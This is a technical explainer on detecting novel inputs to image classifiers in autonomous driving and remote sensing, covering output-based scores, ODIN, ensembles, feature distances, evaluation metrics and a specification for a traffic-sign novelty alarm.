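# Novelty detection for safety-critical classifiers in autonomous driving and remote sensing

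## What a classifier does with something new, and what should raise an alarm

Novelty detection means detecting, while a trained classifier is in use, that an input belongs to none of the classes the classifier learned. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. In driving and remote sensing, the inputs are mostly images. Engineers make a classifier by showing a neural network many labelled examples and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The list of classes stays the same after training, while roads, vehicles and landscapes go on changing. A novelty detector computes a novelty score for each input, which is higher when the input looks less like the known classes. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm so that the system does not act on the label as it stands. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution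 Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that a car should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets an object that was absent from its training data.

A classifier gives a new kind of object the name of a class it already has, whereas a person would probably admit to not knowing what the object is. This can happen when a road authority introduces a traffic sign after a car's sign classifier has finished training. It can also happen when a carmaker brings out a new design of turn signal, such as a strip of light that fills from the middle outward, and classifiers in the cars behind have to recognize it. In remote sensing, a land-cover classifier assigns each patch of a satellite image a type such as cropland or forest, and it will mislabel a solar park if the map's legend has no entry for one.

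### From an image to one label

Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, lay out the usual chain of steps. The network first condenses the image into features, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in one of their networks) that training has shaped to help tell classes apart. A last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the products, once per class. The result is one raw number per class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. Softmax is the formula that turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive shares that sum to one:

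$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The class with the largest share becomes the label, and that largest share is the classifier's confidence.

Given a clear photograph of a 50 km/h limit sign, a sign classifier with only four classes might output logits of 6 for "limit 50", 3 for "limit 80", 1 for "no overtaking" and 0 for "stop". Softmax turns these into 94.4%, 4.7%, 0.6% and 0.2%. If the camera then sees a sign introduced last month that matches none of the four classes very well, the logits might be 2, −1, −3 and −4. Each logit is 4 lower than before, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the percentages are the same and the car receives "limit 50, 94%" both times.

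The formula has no term for "none of these". The $K$ shares always sum to 1, so the largest can never fall below $1/K$. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces this to the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. *Latent Cognizance* (2021) more usefully interprets a class's share as its probability given that the input belongs to some trained class. The new sign belongs to none of them, so the 94% is not the probability of anything the driver cares about.

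The new sign could also have produced four similar logits, and confidence would then have fallen towards 25%, which is a good warning. Whether this happens depends on which features the network learned, and training on known classes does not specifically favour features that distinguish new objects from those classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. If a dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the model will classify it as a truck with high confidence.

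Adding an "other" class to a classifier can catch new inputs, but only about as well as the engineer predicts them when choosing the training examples. Li and colleagues tested this with a small image network that had two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a setting where such predictions are unrealistic, since each unexpected input differs from the last.

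Some classifiers have a class that sounds like "none of these" but represents a specific, known condition. A turn-signal classifier, for example, needs a "not signalling" class, which it learns from pictures of unlit lamps. If it puts an unfamiliar light strip in that class, the following car gets a confident report that the vehicle ahead will go straight on.

### What an alarm might be asked to catch

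A novel class is one that was absent from training but appears in use. Any label the classifier gives it is wrong, because the correct label is not among those it can choose. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) describes a bear in a residential street, which belongs to a novel class if the training data contained no bears. The new sign, the new lamp and the solar park also belong to novel classes.

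Appearance shift (or covariate shift) occurs when a known class is seen under new conditions, such as a stop sign in fog or a forest photographed by another satellite. The classifier may well still label it correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the brightness factor from 1 to 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no principled way to decide at which level the images stop being familiar. An alarm that rejects all images at the second level, where accuracy is 80.4%, discards about four correct labels for every wrong one.

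Engineers try to make a classifier's output stay the same when only the appearance of the input changes. Li and colleagues point out that using the same output to detect a change of appearance works against that design. Yang and colleagues consider it controversial to reject shifted inputs in ordinary image classification, but they accept it for some high-risk uses, such as medical imaging, where a model should answer only for data just like its training data.

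A classifier can also make plain errors on known classes, such as reading a clean, well-lit 50 sign as 80. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats detecting such errors as separate from novelty detection, but the two are hard to separate in practice because low confidence accompanies both. Li and colleagues studied photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, that show several objects and could reasonably be given several labels. Networks trained on ImageNet were markedly less confident about these photographs, although nothing in them was new, and a confidence-based score could barely distinguish them from truly novel images. Confidence measures how sure the network is of which label fits, which is different from whether the image is familiar.

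The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, certain weather or daylight. A vehicle can leave this domain without encountering anything the classifier would flag as novel. In one of Breitenstein and colleagues' examples, a family drives from continental Europe through the Channel Tunnel to Britain, where traffic keeps left. The classifier may still read signs correctly, but if the designers specified right-hand traffic, the system should stop operating. The vehicle's position is a better way to detect this than any novelty score.

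These categories do not cover everything that can go wrong. Breitenstein and colleagues also list a tree lying across the street after a storm, which is a known object that is correctly labelled but in the wrong place.

Car safety engineers have used some of these distinctions for years. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, match them to the automotive standard ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a component failure. They classify inputs unlike the training data under the standard's "unsafe-unknown" category and inputs from outside the operational design domain under "unsafe-known", and they treat detectors for errors on familiar inputs as a separate group.

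An alarm that catches only novel classes misses the classifier's errors on known ones. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every novel image and accepts every known one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it stopped. In most of their 18 novelty experiments, it missed more than 7% of the errors. It would miss a larger share on a road, where novel inputs are much rarer than in their test sets. For example, if one input in a hundred is novel, the network with 93.7% accuracy will misclassify all 100 novel inputs out of 10,000, along with about 620 known ones. The perfect detector would then stop roughly 14% of the errors, and the rest would need some other safeguard.

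### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses these distinctions to divide the work among monitors, the components that watch a model in operation and can reject its outputs.

An operating-domain monitor checks explicit rules about conditions such as position, speed, weather and time of day, often using other sensors. Because it consists mostly of such rules, engineers can verify and certify it. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data and, in this scheme, may not use the model's internal features or outputs. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model is failing. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct, a definition Dario and colleagues take from Guérin and colleagues. Any monitor that uses the model's internal features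 or outputs is of this third kind, including most methods published as out-of-distribution detectors. Dario and colleagues tested the three in series on images of airport runways.

An alarm built on softmax confidence therefore tracks the model's failures rather than novelty itself. When it fires, the cause may be a new sign or a bad reading of an old one, and the alarm alone doesn't show which. A maintenance team that treats the alarm log as a list of new signs will find many faded and half-hidden old ones in it. A log with few or no alarms is even weaker evidence that no new signs have appeared, because the classifier may have misread them with full confidence.

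Even with this division, a confidence alarm should still catch a novel sign. The classifier's label for a novel class is always wrong, so a monitor that caught all failures would also catch every input from a novel class. An input-only monitor can use statistics such as brightness and saturation to detect fog or a failing camera, but a new sign photographed on a clear day has ordinary brightness. Dario and colleagues concede that detecting new content from the input alone is harder, since the monitor then has to interpret the image itself.

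The terminology is not settled. Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-model-scope" refer to two ways of evaluating a monitor, not two kinds of monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an input that fails to activate the internal features the model should base its answer on. That paper starts from guidance by EASA, the European aviation regulator, which sets the input, the output, and the model's internal representation of the situation as targets for monitoring.

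Older terms cause similar trouble. Yang and colleagues separate them as follows.

- Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a predefined "normal", in content or in appearance, and treats the normal inputs as one undivided group.
- Novelty detection flags inputs that fall into no training class, without having to sort the rest.
- Open-set recognition sorts the known classes correctly and rejects the unknown ones.
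- Out-of-distribution detection rejects inputs from a different distribution than the training data without harming the sorting of known classes; in practice "different" nearly always means new classes, which makes it almost a synonym for open-set recognition.

Not everyone follows this usage. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a zebra among horses an anomaly and a new breed of horse a novelty. But for a classifier with a single class "horse", the new breed is not a novel class. The images that the experimenters held back from training are a safer guide to what a paper tests than the word in its title.

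### Near and far

A novel input is called near if it closely resembles a known class and far if it resembles none. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes that near inputs lie close to the boundary of the training data and are easy to mistake for known ones, while far inputs are very easy to detect. *COOkeD* (2025) adds that far inputs are easier because near test sets change only the class, while far ones usually change the appearance too, which gives the detector a second signal.

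Inputs far from the training data are not always very easy to detect. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on close-up pictures of striped surfaces, taken from a texture collection that Valdenegro-Toro lists as far from ImageNet. Scores based on the networks' output did about as well as guessing. The distance a person perceives between images can differ greatly from the distance a network computes.

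Near novelty deserves most of the attention in safety work, but many published tests neglect it. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that researchers commonly train on classes such as cats, cars and birds, then test on pictures of bedrooms, towers and bare ground. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) warns that even the usual near tests understate the difficulty when known and novel inputs overlap heavily, as when the same face appears with a different expression.

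Traffic signs are close to that extreme. Road authorities reuse shapes, colours and lettering so that drivers can guess what a new sign means. A new speed limit sign has the same red ring and white disc as the speed limit signs the classifier was trained on, and perhaps shares a digit with one of them. Good results on images of bedrooms and towers are poor evidence that an alarm would go off for the new sign.

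### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a tester feeds the sign classifier 1,000 images of known signs and 100 of novel ones, and sets the threshold so that 95% of the known signs pass without an alarm. The counts below are invented.

| Input | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sign | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Novel sign | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of novel inputs that raise an alarm, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of known-class inputs that raise one, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

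FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is in most of this literature the share of novel inputs that pass as known when 95% of known inputs pass. The name confuses newcomers because the "positive" class is the known one, as *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) makes explicit, so a "false positive" is a missed novelty, not a false alarm. The table's FPR95 of 60% is realistic. With ImageNet as the known data, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores based on the output.

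AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores as more novel than a randomly chosen known one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. Because it averages over all thresholds, a detector with a high AUROC can still have serious misses. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing, and measured an AUROC of 0.97 for a score based on how evenly the network spread its output over the classes. The network still classified some of the clothes as digits with very little uncertainty.

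Authors differ on which class counts as positive. AUROC is unaffected so long as the score changes direction too, but FPR95 becomes a different quantity. Bhatti and colleagues count unknown images as positive and set the threshold so that the system rejects 95% of them. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of known images wrongly rejected at that threshold. It was 87% when they used softmax confidence on an older type of network and 40% on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. A reader used to the more common definition would take the 87% for the share of unknown images that the system accepts as known. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found both versions in studies that cite one another, without any explicit note of the switch. Some authors report the complement, 100% minus FPR95, under another name. Valdenegro-Toro notes that the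 direction of the score also varies, with low values marking novelty in some methods.

None of these measures accounts for whether the classifier labels known signs correctly. If it reads a 50 sign as an 80 and raises no alarm, the result counts as a success because the sign is a known one.

### A specification for the sign case

Before choosing a score, the engineer has to write down what the alarm is for. For example, a car might operate in one country, where the authorities occasionally add a new sign, and adjust its speed and give way according to the signs it reads. A first specification for its alarm might be as follows.

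- The alarm must catch any new sign that restricts what the car may do, such as a lower limit, a ban on entry or a duty to give way. The test set must include signs that differ from a known one only in a digit or a pictogram.
- The dangerous confusions are those in which the familiar name permits what the new sign forbids: a new 40 limit read as 80, or a new give-way sign read as a sign of priority. The tester should report the detection rate for these pairs separately, because a good average over all novel signs can hide a failure here.
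- A confusion on the cautious side is less dangerous but not harmless. A car that takes a new advisory sign on a motorway for a 30 limit may brake hard in front of a lorry.
- Confusions that leave the car's behaviour unchanged are harmless. If the classifier takes a new sign for a museum for the sign of a campsite, the car does nothing in either case, and an alarm is only a nuisance. The same goes for a redesigned pictogram that the classifier still reads under its correct old name.
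- The alarm is not the safeguard against misread ordinary signs, which need an error test of their own, or against driving in another country, which a position check can catch. It also cannot help with a sign that the earlier detection stage never picked out of the camera image, since the classifier then receives nothing to score.

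## Computing a novelty score from the classifier's output

Once the specification exists, the alarm needs a novelty score to compare with its threshold. The scores that take the least extra computation are based on the logits, which the classifier computes anyway. They require no retraining and no pictures of new signs, so an engineer can add them to a classifier that another team has already finished.

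A sign classifier with three classes might produce the logits (12, 7, 5) for a clear photograph of a known sign and (6, 1, −1) for a novel sign. Each of the novel sign's logits is 6 lower, so softmax gives both signs the same probabilities (0.9924, 0.0067 and 0.0009). The table lists five scores for the two signs, each defined so that a higher value means a more novel input.

| Novelty score | Formula | Known sign | Novel sign |
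|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | $1 - p_{\max}$ | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Margin | $1 - (p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}})$ | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Maximum logit | $-z_{\max}$ | −12 | −6 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | −12.008 | −6.008 |

All five need a single pass of the image through the network and then a few operations per class, which cost next to nothing.

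### Scores built from the softmax shares

Softmax confidence is the oldest of the five for neural networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, after observing that a well-trained network's highest class probability tends to be larger for known images than for novel ones. Papers usually call it MSP, for maximum softmax probability.

The margin is the difference between the two largest shares, so it is small when two classes are nearly tied for the largest share. Entropy depends on all the shares. It is 0 when one class has a share of 1 and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes have equal shares. These scores can rank inputs differently. The shares (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but the first has the smaller margin (0 against 0.25) and the second has the higher entropy (1.04 against 0.69). The first input is therefore more novel by margin, and the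 second is more novel by entropy. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a 2023 variant called generalized entropy outperformed the best methods of its time that work on an already trained classifier.

The two signs in the example have identical shares, so neither these scores nor any other formula based only on the shares can separate them.

### Scores that keep the size of the logits

The maximum logit score skips softmax and uses the classifier's largest raw output. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a novel input does not strongly activate any known class. The score dates from 2019, when its proposers found that softmax confidence performed poorly on large, difficult image collections. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write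 that the maximum logit and softmax confidence often perform alike on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but that the maximum logit can do substantially better on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

Energy, introduced in 2020, combines all the logits. Its sum of exponentials is the denominator of softmax, which leads to a simple relation that Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, use to compare the scores:

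$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The right-hand side is 12 − 12.008 = −0.008 for the known sign and 6 − 6.008 = −0.008 for the novel sign. The subtraction removes the overall size of the logits, which was the only thing that distinguished the two signs.

Energy and the maximum logit are closely related. The log of the summed exponentials always lies between $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\max} + \log K$, so the two scores differ by at most 1.1 with three classes and at most 6.9 with a thousand. They are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the rest. When several classes have high logits, those below the maximum make an input look more familiar under energy but less familiar under softmax confidence.

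The sign of the energy score causes mistakes because some papers drop the minus sign so that higher values mean "known". Bhatti and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign but still treat higher values as more novel. An engineer who copied both the formula and that interpretation would get the ranking backwards, and an AUROC of 0.87 would become 0.13.

#### When the size of the logits misleads

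Suppose a sun-bleached sign from a known class produces logits (5, 0, −2), because its faded colours activate every feature weakly. A novel sign with fresh, saturated paint produces (11, 9.5, 8), because it shares a few strong features with all three classes. The maximum logit is 5 for the faded sign and 11 for the novel one, and the energies are −5.0 and −11.2. With either score, a threshold between the two values flags the faded sign as novel and misses the sign that is actually novel. Softmax confidence ranks the two signs correctly, at 0.992 for the faded sign and 0.786 for the novel one.

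Ordinary training does not prevent this. The usual training objective depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit of an image leaves the objective unchanged. Any tendency for known images to have larger logits than novel ones is a by-product of training, and its strength may vary between networks.

Shijo and colleagues at Panasonic Automotive Systems found such differences when they compared the scores using ImageNet as the known data. On MobileNetV3, FPR95 was 75.0% for softmax confidence, 66.4% for the maximum logit and 64.3% for energy. On ResNet-50d the order reversed, with 77.8% for softmax confidence, 80.3% for the maximum logit and 86.1% for energy. On Swin, the maximum logit was best at 47.9%. They conclude that the logits below the top one can count for or against novelty depending on the network, so a formula that fixes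 their sign in advance will suit only some networks.

### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the image

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tried to widen the gap in softmax confidence between known and novel images. Their method, ODIN, makes two changes. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

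$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the classes' shares more equal and can change which of two images has the higher confidence. At $T = 1$, logits of (10, 5, 5) give a confidence of 0.987, and logits of (10, 6, −2) give 0.982. At $T = 1000$, the second image has the higher confidence, 0.3351 compared with 0.3344. The score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit at high temperatures, whereas at $T = 1$ it depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits.

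Changing the temperature alone does not separate the two signs in the running example. Their logits differ by the same constant for every class, which cancels in the softmax, so their confidences are equal at every temperature. At $T = 1000$, both are 0.3347.

The second change is to the image. ODIN computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the log of the top share, then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

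$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x;T)\big)$$

The network then processes the altered image, and the new confidence is the score. Liang and colleagues found that the nudge can raise confidence more for known images than for novel ones. It can change the confidence by different amounts for two images with identical shares, so this step could separate the two signs where temperature could not. The step requires a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass. In-car software built only to run a trained network may not support the backward pass.

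In 2017, ODIN cut FPR95 from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet network, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and cropped patches from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, as the novel data. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, as the known data, it cut FPR95 for shrunken TinyImageNet images from 82.2% to 44.3%, so more than two in five of them still went undetected.

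However, Liang and colleagues tuned the method separately for each novel dataset. They took 1,000 images from the dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and kept the settings with the lowest FPR95. They report that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant, but tuning still requires images of the novelty, which cannot be collected for a road sign that does not exist yet. The figures are better read as ODIN's performance when developers have a fair idea of what the novelty will look like.

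### Scores that need several outputs

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In test-time dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network perhaps ten times, getting ten slightly different sets of shares. An ensemble instead gets different sets of shares by running the image through several networks, usually trained from different random starting points. With either method, the engineer can average the shares and take the maximum or the entropy of the average. These are the two scores *COOkeD* considers for its ensemble.

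Suppose three networks examine the novel sign. Two put it in the first class with the shares from the running example, and the third is just as confident about the second class. The averaged shares are 0.664, 0.335 and 0.001, so confidence falls from 0.992 to 0.664. The entropy of the average is 0.645, although the three individual entropies average only 0.047. The difference, about 0.6, measures how much the networks disagree:

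$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks, $p^{(m)}$ is the set of shares from network $m$, and $\bar{p}$ is their average. If all three networks put the known sign in the correct class, their disagreement on it is close to zero.

The amount of computation grows with the number of passes. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, ten in sequence take 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 3 metres. An ensemble must also keep every network in memory.

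The approach works only if the networks disagree about novel inputs, and they may not. Li and colleagues point out that such disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With more and more pictures of known signs, all the networks converge on the same answers, even about signs none of them has seen. They illustrated this with a classifier trained on airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a method that represents uncertainty about the last layer's weights. As they added training images, novelty detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), citing earlier work on medical diagnosis, wrote in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that dropout and ensembles help to correct confidence on familiar data but cannot be used to detect novel inputs.

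Even the direction of the effect needs checking, because a detector that treats instability as a sign of novelty may flag known inputs instead. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, made seven to nine copies of one network, added random noise to each copy's weights, and measured how much the copies' average output differed from the original's. The difference was larger for known inputs than for novel ones, so their detector flags inputs with a small difference. Their data came from industrial control systems, not cameras, and the separation weakened when novel and known classes overlapped.

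### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, eventually become more confident as inputs move further from the training data, although we might expect them to become less sure.

These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The remaining operations are weighted sums or simple steps such as taking a maximum. As long as the same units stay active, each logit is therefore a linear function of the input. The input space divides into a finite number of regions, with one set of linear functions in each.

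Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the largest softmax share approaches 1. With two classes whose logits are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. A temperature does not help, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after division by $T$.

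The maximum logit avoids this problem only sometimes. In the example, it rises from 2 to 20, so the distant input looks increasingly familiar. If the logits were $-\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$ instead, confidence would change in exactly the same way, but the maximum logit would fall from −1 to −10 and could flag the input as novel.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that nothing in a ReLU network's design makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. By contrast, they proved that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distance to stored training examples, gives nearly equal shares to all classes when the input is far from all those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative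 Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by adding an extra class, constructed so that its share overtakes the others far from the data.

Softmax confidence performs poorly in some image experiments. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with images of pure random noise. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, softmax confidence accepted 98.2% of the noise. The AUROC was 0.84, so a reader who saw only that figure would have had little hint of the problem.

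### Why near novelty is hard for another reason

A new sign is close to the training data in this sense, since most of its parts appear on known signs. This is a problem because the classifier uses these shared parts to identify a known class.

Suppose the three classes are "limit 50", "limit 80" and "stop". To recognize an 80, the network might only need a red ring and a first digit with a closed lower loop. A new "limit 60" sign has both. Its logits could well be (7, 12, 5), which would give every score in the opening table the same value as for the clear photograph of a known sign. The network would have detected both features correctly, but none of the five formulas could distinguish the new sign from the known one.

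Li and colleagues used a small network to reproduce their example of a dog misclassified as a truck. The network's confidence scores for the truck class had almost exactly the same distribution for photographs of dogs as for photographs of real trucks, although the dogs were clearly recognizable.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, describe the same blind spot geometrically. Each logit measures the feature vector along one direction, set by the weights of that class. With 2,048 features and three classes, the logits respond to at most three independent directions, so a new sign can differ from the known ones in any of the other 2,045 without changing any logit. Feature-based scores are computed from the feature vector itself and are meant to use the information that the logits discard, but they also fail if the network never learned a feature for the difference.

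Far novelties other than the striped textures can also be hard to detect. Yang, Kim and Bahk measured the AUROC of the energy score on Swin-B, a transformer network trained on ImageNet. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 on three near datasets and from 0.77 to 0.95 on five far ones, where it was lowest for photographs of places and highest for photographs of plants and animals. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, handwritten digits were the hardest of eight datasets to detect, with an AUROC of 0.73.

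### Does any score win consistently?

Yang, Kim and Bahk compared the three most common output scores on five networks, each with eight novel datasets. The table gives the average AUROC, then the average FPR95.

| Network and known data | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.782 / 79.2% | 0.802 / 77.6% | 0.803 / 76.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.744 / 83.7% | 0.772 / 82.3% | 0.772 / 81.9% |
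| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.788 / 72.5% | 0.822 / 67.1% | 0.820 / 67.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.799 / 68.2% | 0.804 / 61.0% | 0.793 / 60.7% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.850 / 51.6% | 0.852 / 44.8% | 0.840 / 44.8% |

In these figures, the maximum logit beats softmax confidence in every comparison, though its lead in AUROC is tiny on the last two networks, both transformers. On those two, energy has a worse AUROC than softmax confidence but a better FPR95.

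Other comparisons favor softmax confidence over energy. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also used ResNet-50 with ImageNet, but with five novel datasets. Softmax confidence had a lower FPR95 than energy on four of them, including both near ones (54.1% against 60.6% on NINCO, a hand-checked near dataset). Energy had the lower FPR95 only on textures (45.8% against 50.6%).

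Even for a single network, the better score can depend on the novel data. For a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 77.4% for softmax confidence and 80.4% for the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked collection of classes missing from ImageNet. On textures, the figures were 66.2% and 54.4%. Testing only on textures would therefore favor the maximum logit by a wide margin, although it does slightly worse on new kinds of object.

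How a classifier is trained also affects novelty detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the network design and the known data fixed and compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. They ran 21 detectors on eight novel datasets, and no detector was best throughout. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard model, about 76%, and then declined slightly. Some of the recipes that raise accuracy further, such as MixUp and CutMix, train on blends or patchworks of two images. These recipes narrowed the range of the maximum logits, so known and novel images overlapped more. Retraining a sign classifier with a more accurate recipe may therefore weaken novelty detection, even if the detector itself is unchanged. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reported a related effect. When training continued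 beyond 200 passes through CIFAR-10, accuracy kept improving, but detection of house-number images seemed to get worse.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier produced the most systematic ranking, using statistical tests to compare 22 scores. On an older convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were the most consistently top-ranked scores for near novelty. (They call these scores "margin-based", but neither is the margin between the top two softmax shares.) Scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as novelty grew more distant. On a transformer, no family of scores led for near novelty. On both kinds of network, scores based on the softmax shares were best at finding ordinary mistakes on known classes. The best score for detecting a new sign may therefore not be the best for detecting that a known sign was misread.

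All these differences are small compared with the share of novel images that goes undetected when those images closely resemble known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that actually show something outside its thousand classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Since the images passed ImageNet's original human check, they resemble known classes closely, and they come from the same source as the known images, so a detector cannot exploit a change of camera or style. Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a feature-based score, so every output score let through at least that share of the novel images. On eight networks that match images to text, none of seven output scores, including margin and entropy, got below 87.0%.

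A sign classifier may do even worse, because all its classes look alike. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors with strong results on varied collections such as ImageNet degrade when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as remote sensing. The maximum logit is a reasonable first choice for the sign alarm, but the evidence for it is too mixed to rule out the other scores. The engineer can also record softmax confidence, entropy and energy for every image with almost no extra computation, then choose between the scores by testing them on signs that differ from a known one by a single digit or pictogram.

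## Using internal features and retraining when output confidence is not enough

The output scores are all computed from the logits, which leave out most of the information in the features about an image. If these scores are too weak, an engineer can compute a score from the features instead, without changing the classifier, or retrain the classifier so that its confidence falls when a sign is unfamiliar.

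### Distance from the class means

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest known class, relative to how much the known images vary. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the usual steps. After training, the engineer runs the training images through the network and averages the features $\phi$ within each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. One covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, records how the features vary around their means. The novelty score of an image $x$ is then its distance from the closest mean:

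$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where known images barely vary. Suppose one feature typically varies by 4 within a class, another varies by 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. A deviation of 2 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 16. A new sign that shifts a normally steady feature can therefore receive a high score even if its logits look ordinary.

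The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of the same shape. For some networks this is badly wrong. On SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on the near dataset NINCO, compared with 48.2% for softmax confidence. Müller and Hein traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more than the assumption allows. The detector scored images with short feature vectors as familiar whether or not they were. Plain images, such as the uniformly black frame a failed camera might produce, tend to have short feature vectors, and the detector accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of simple synthetic pictures.

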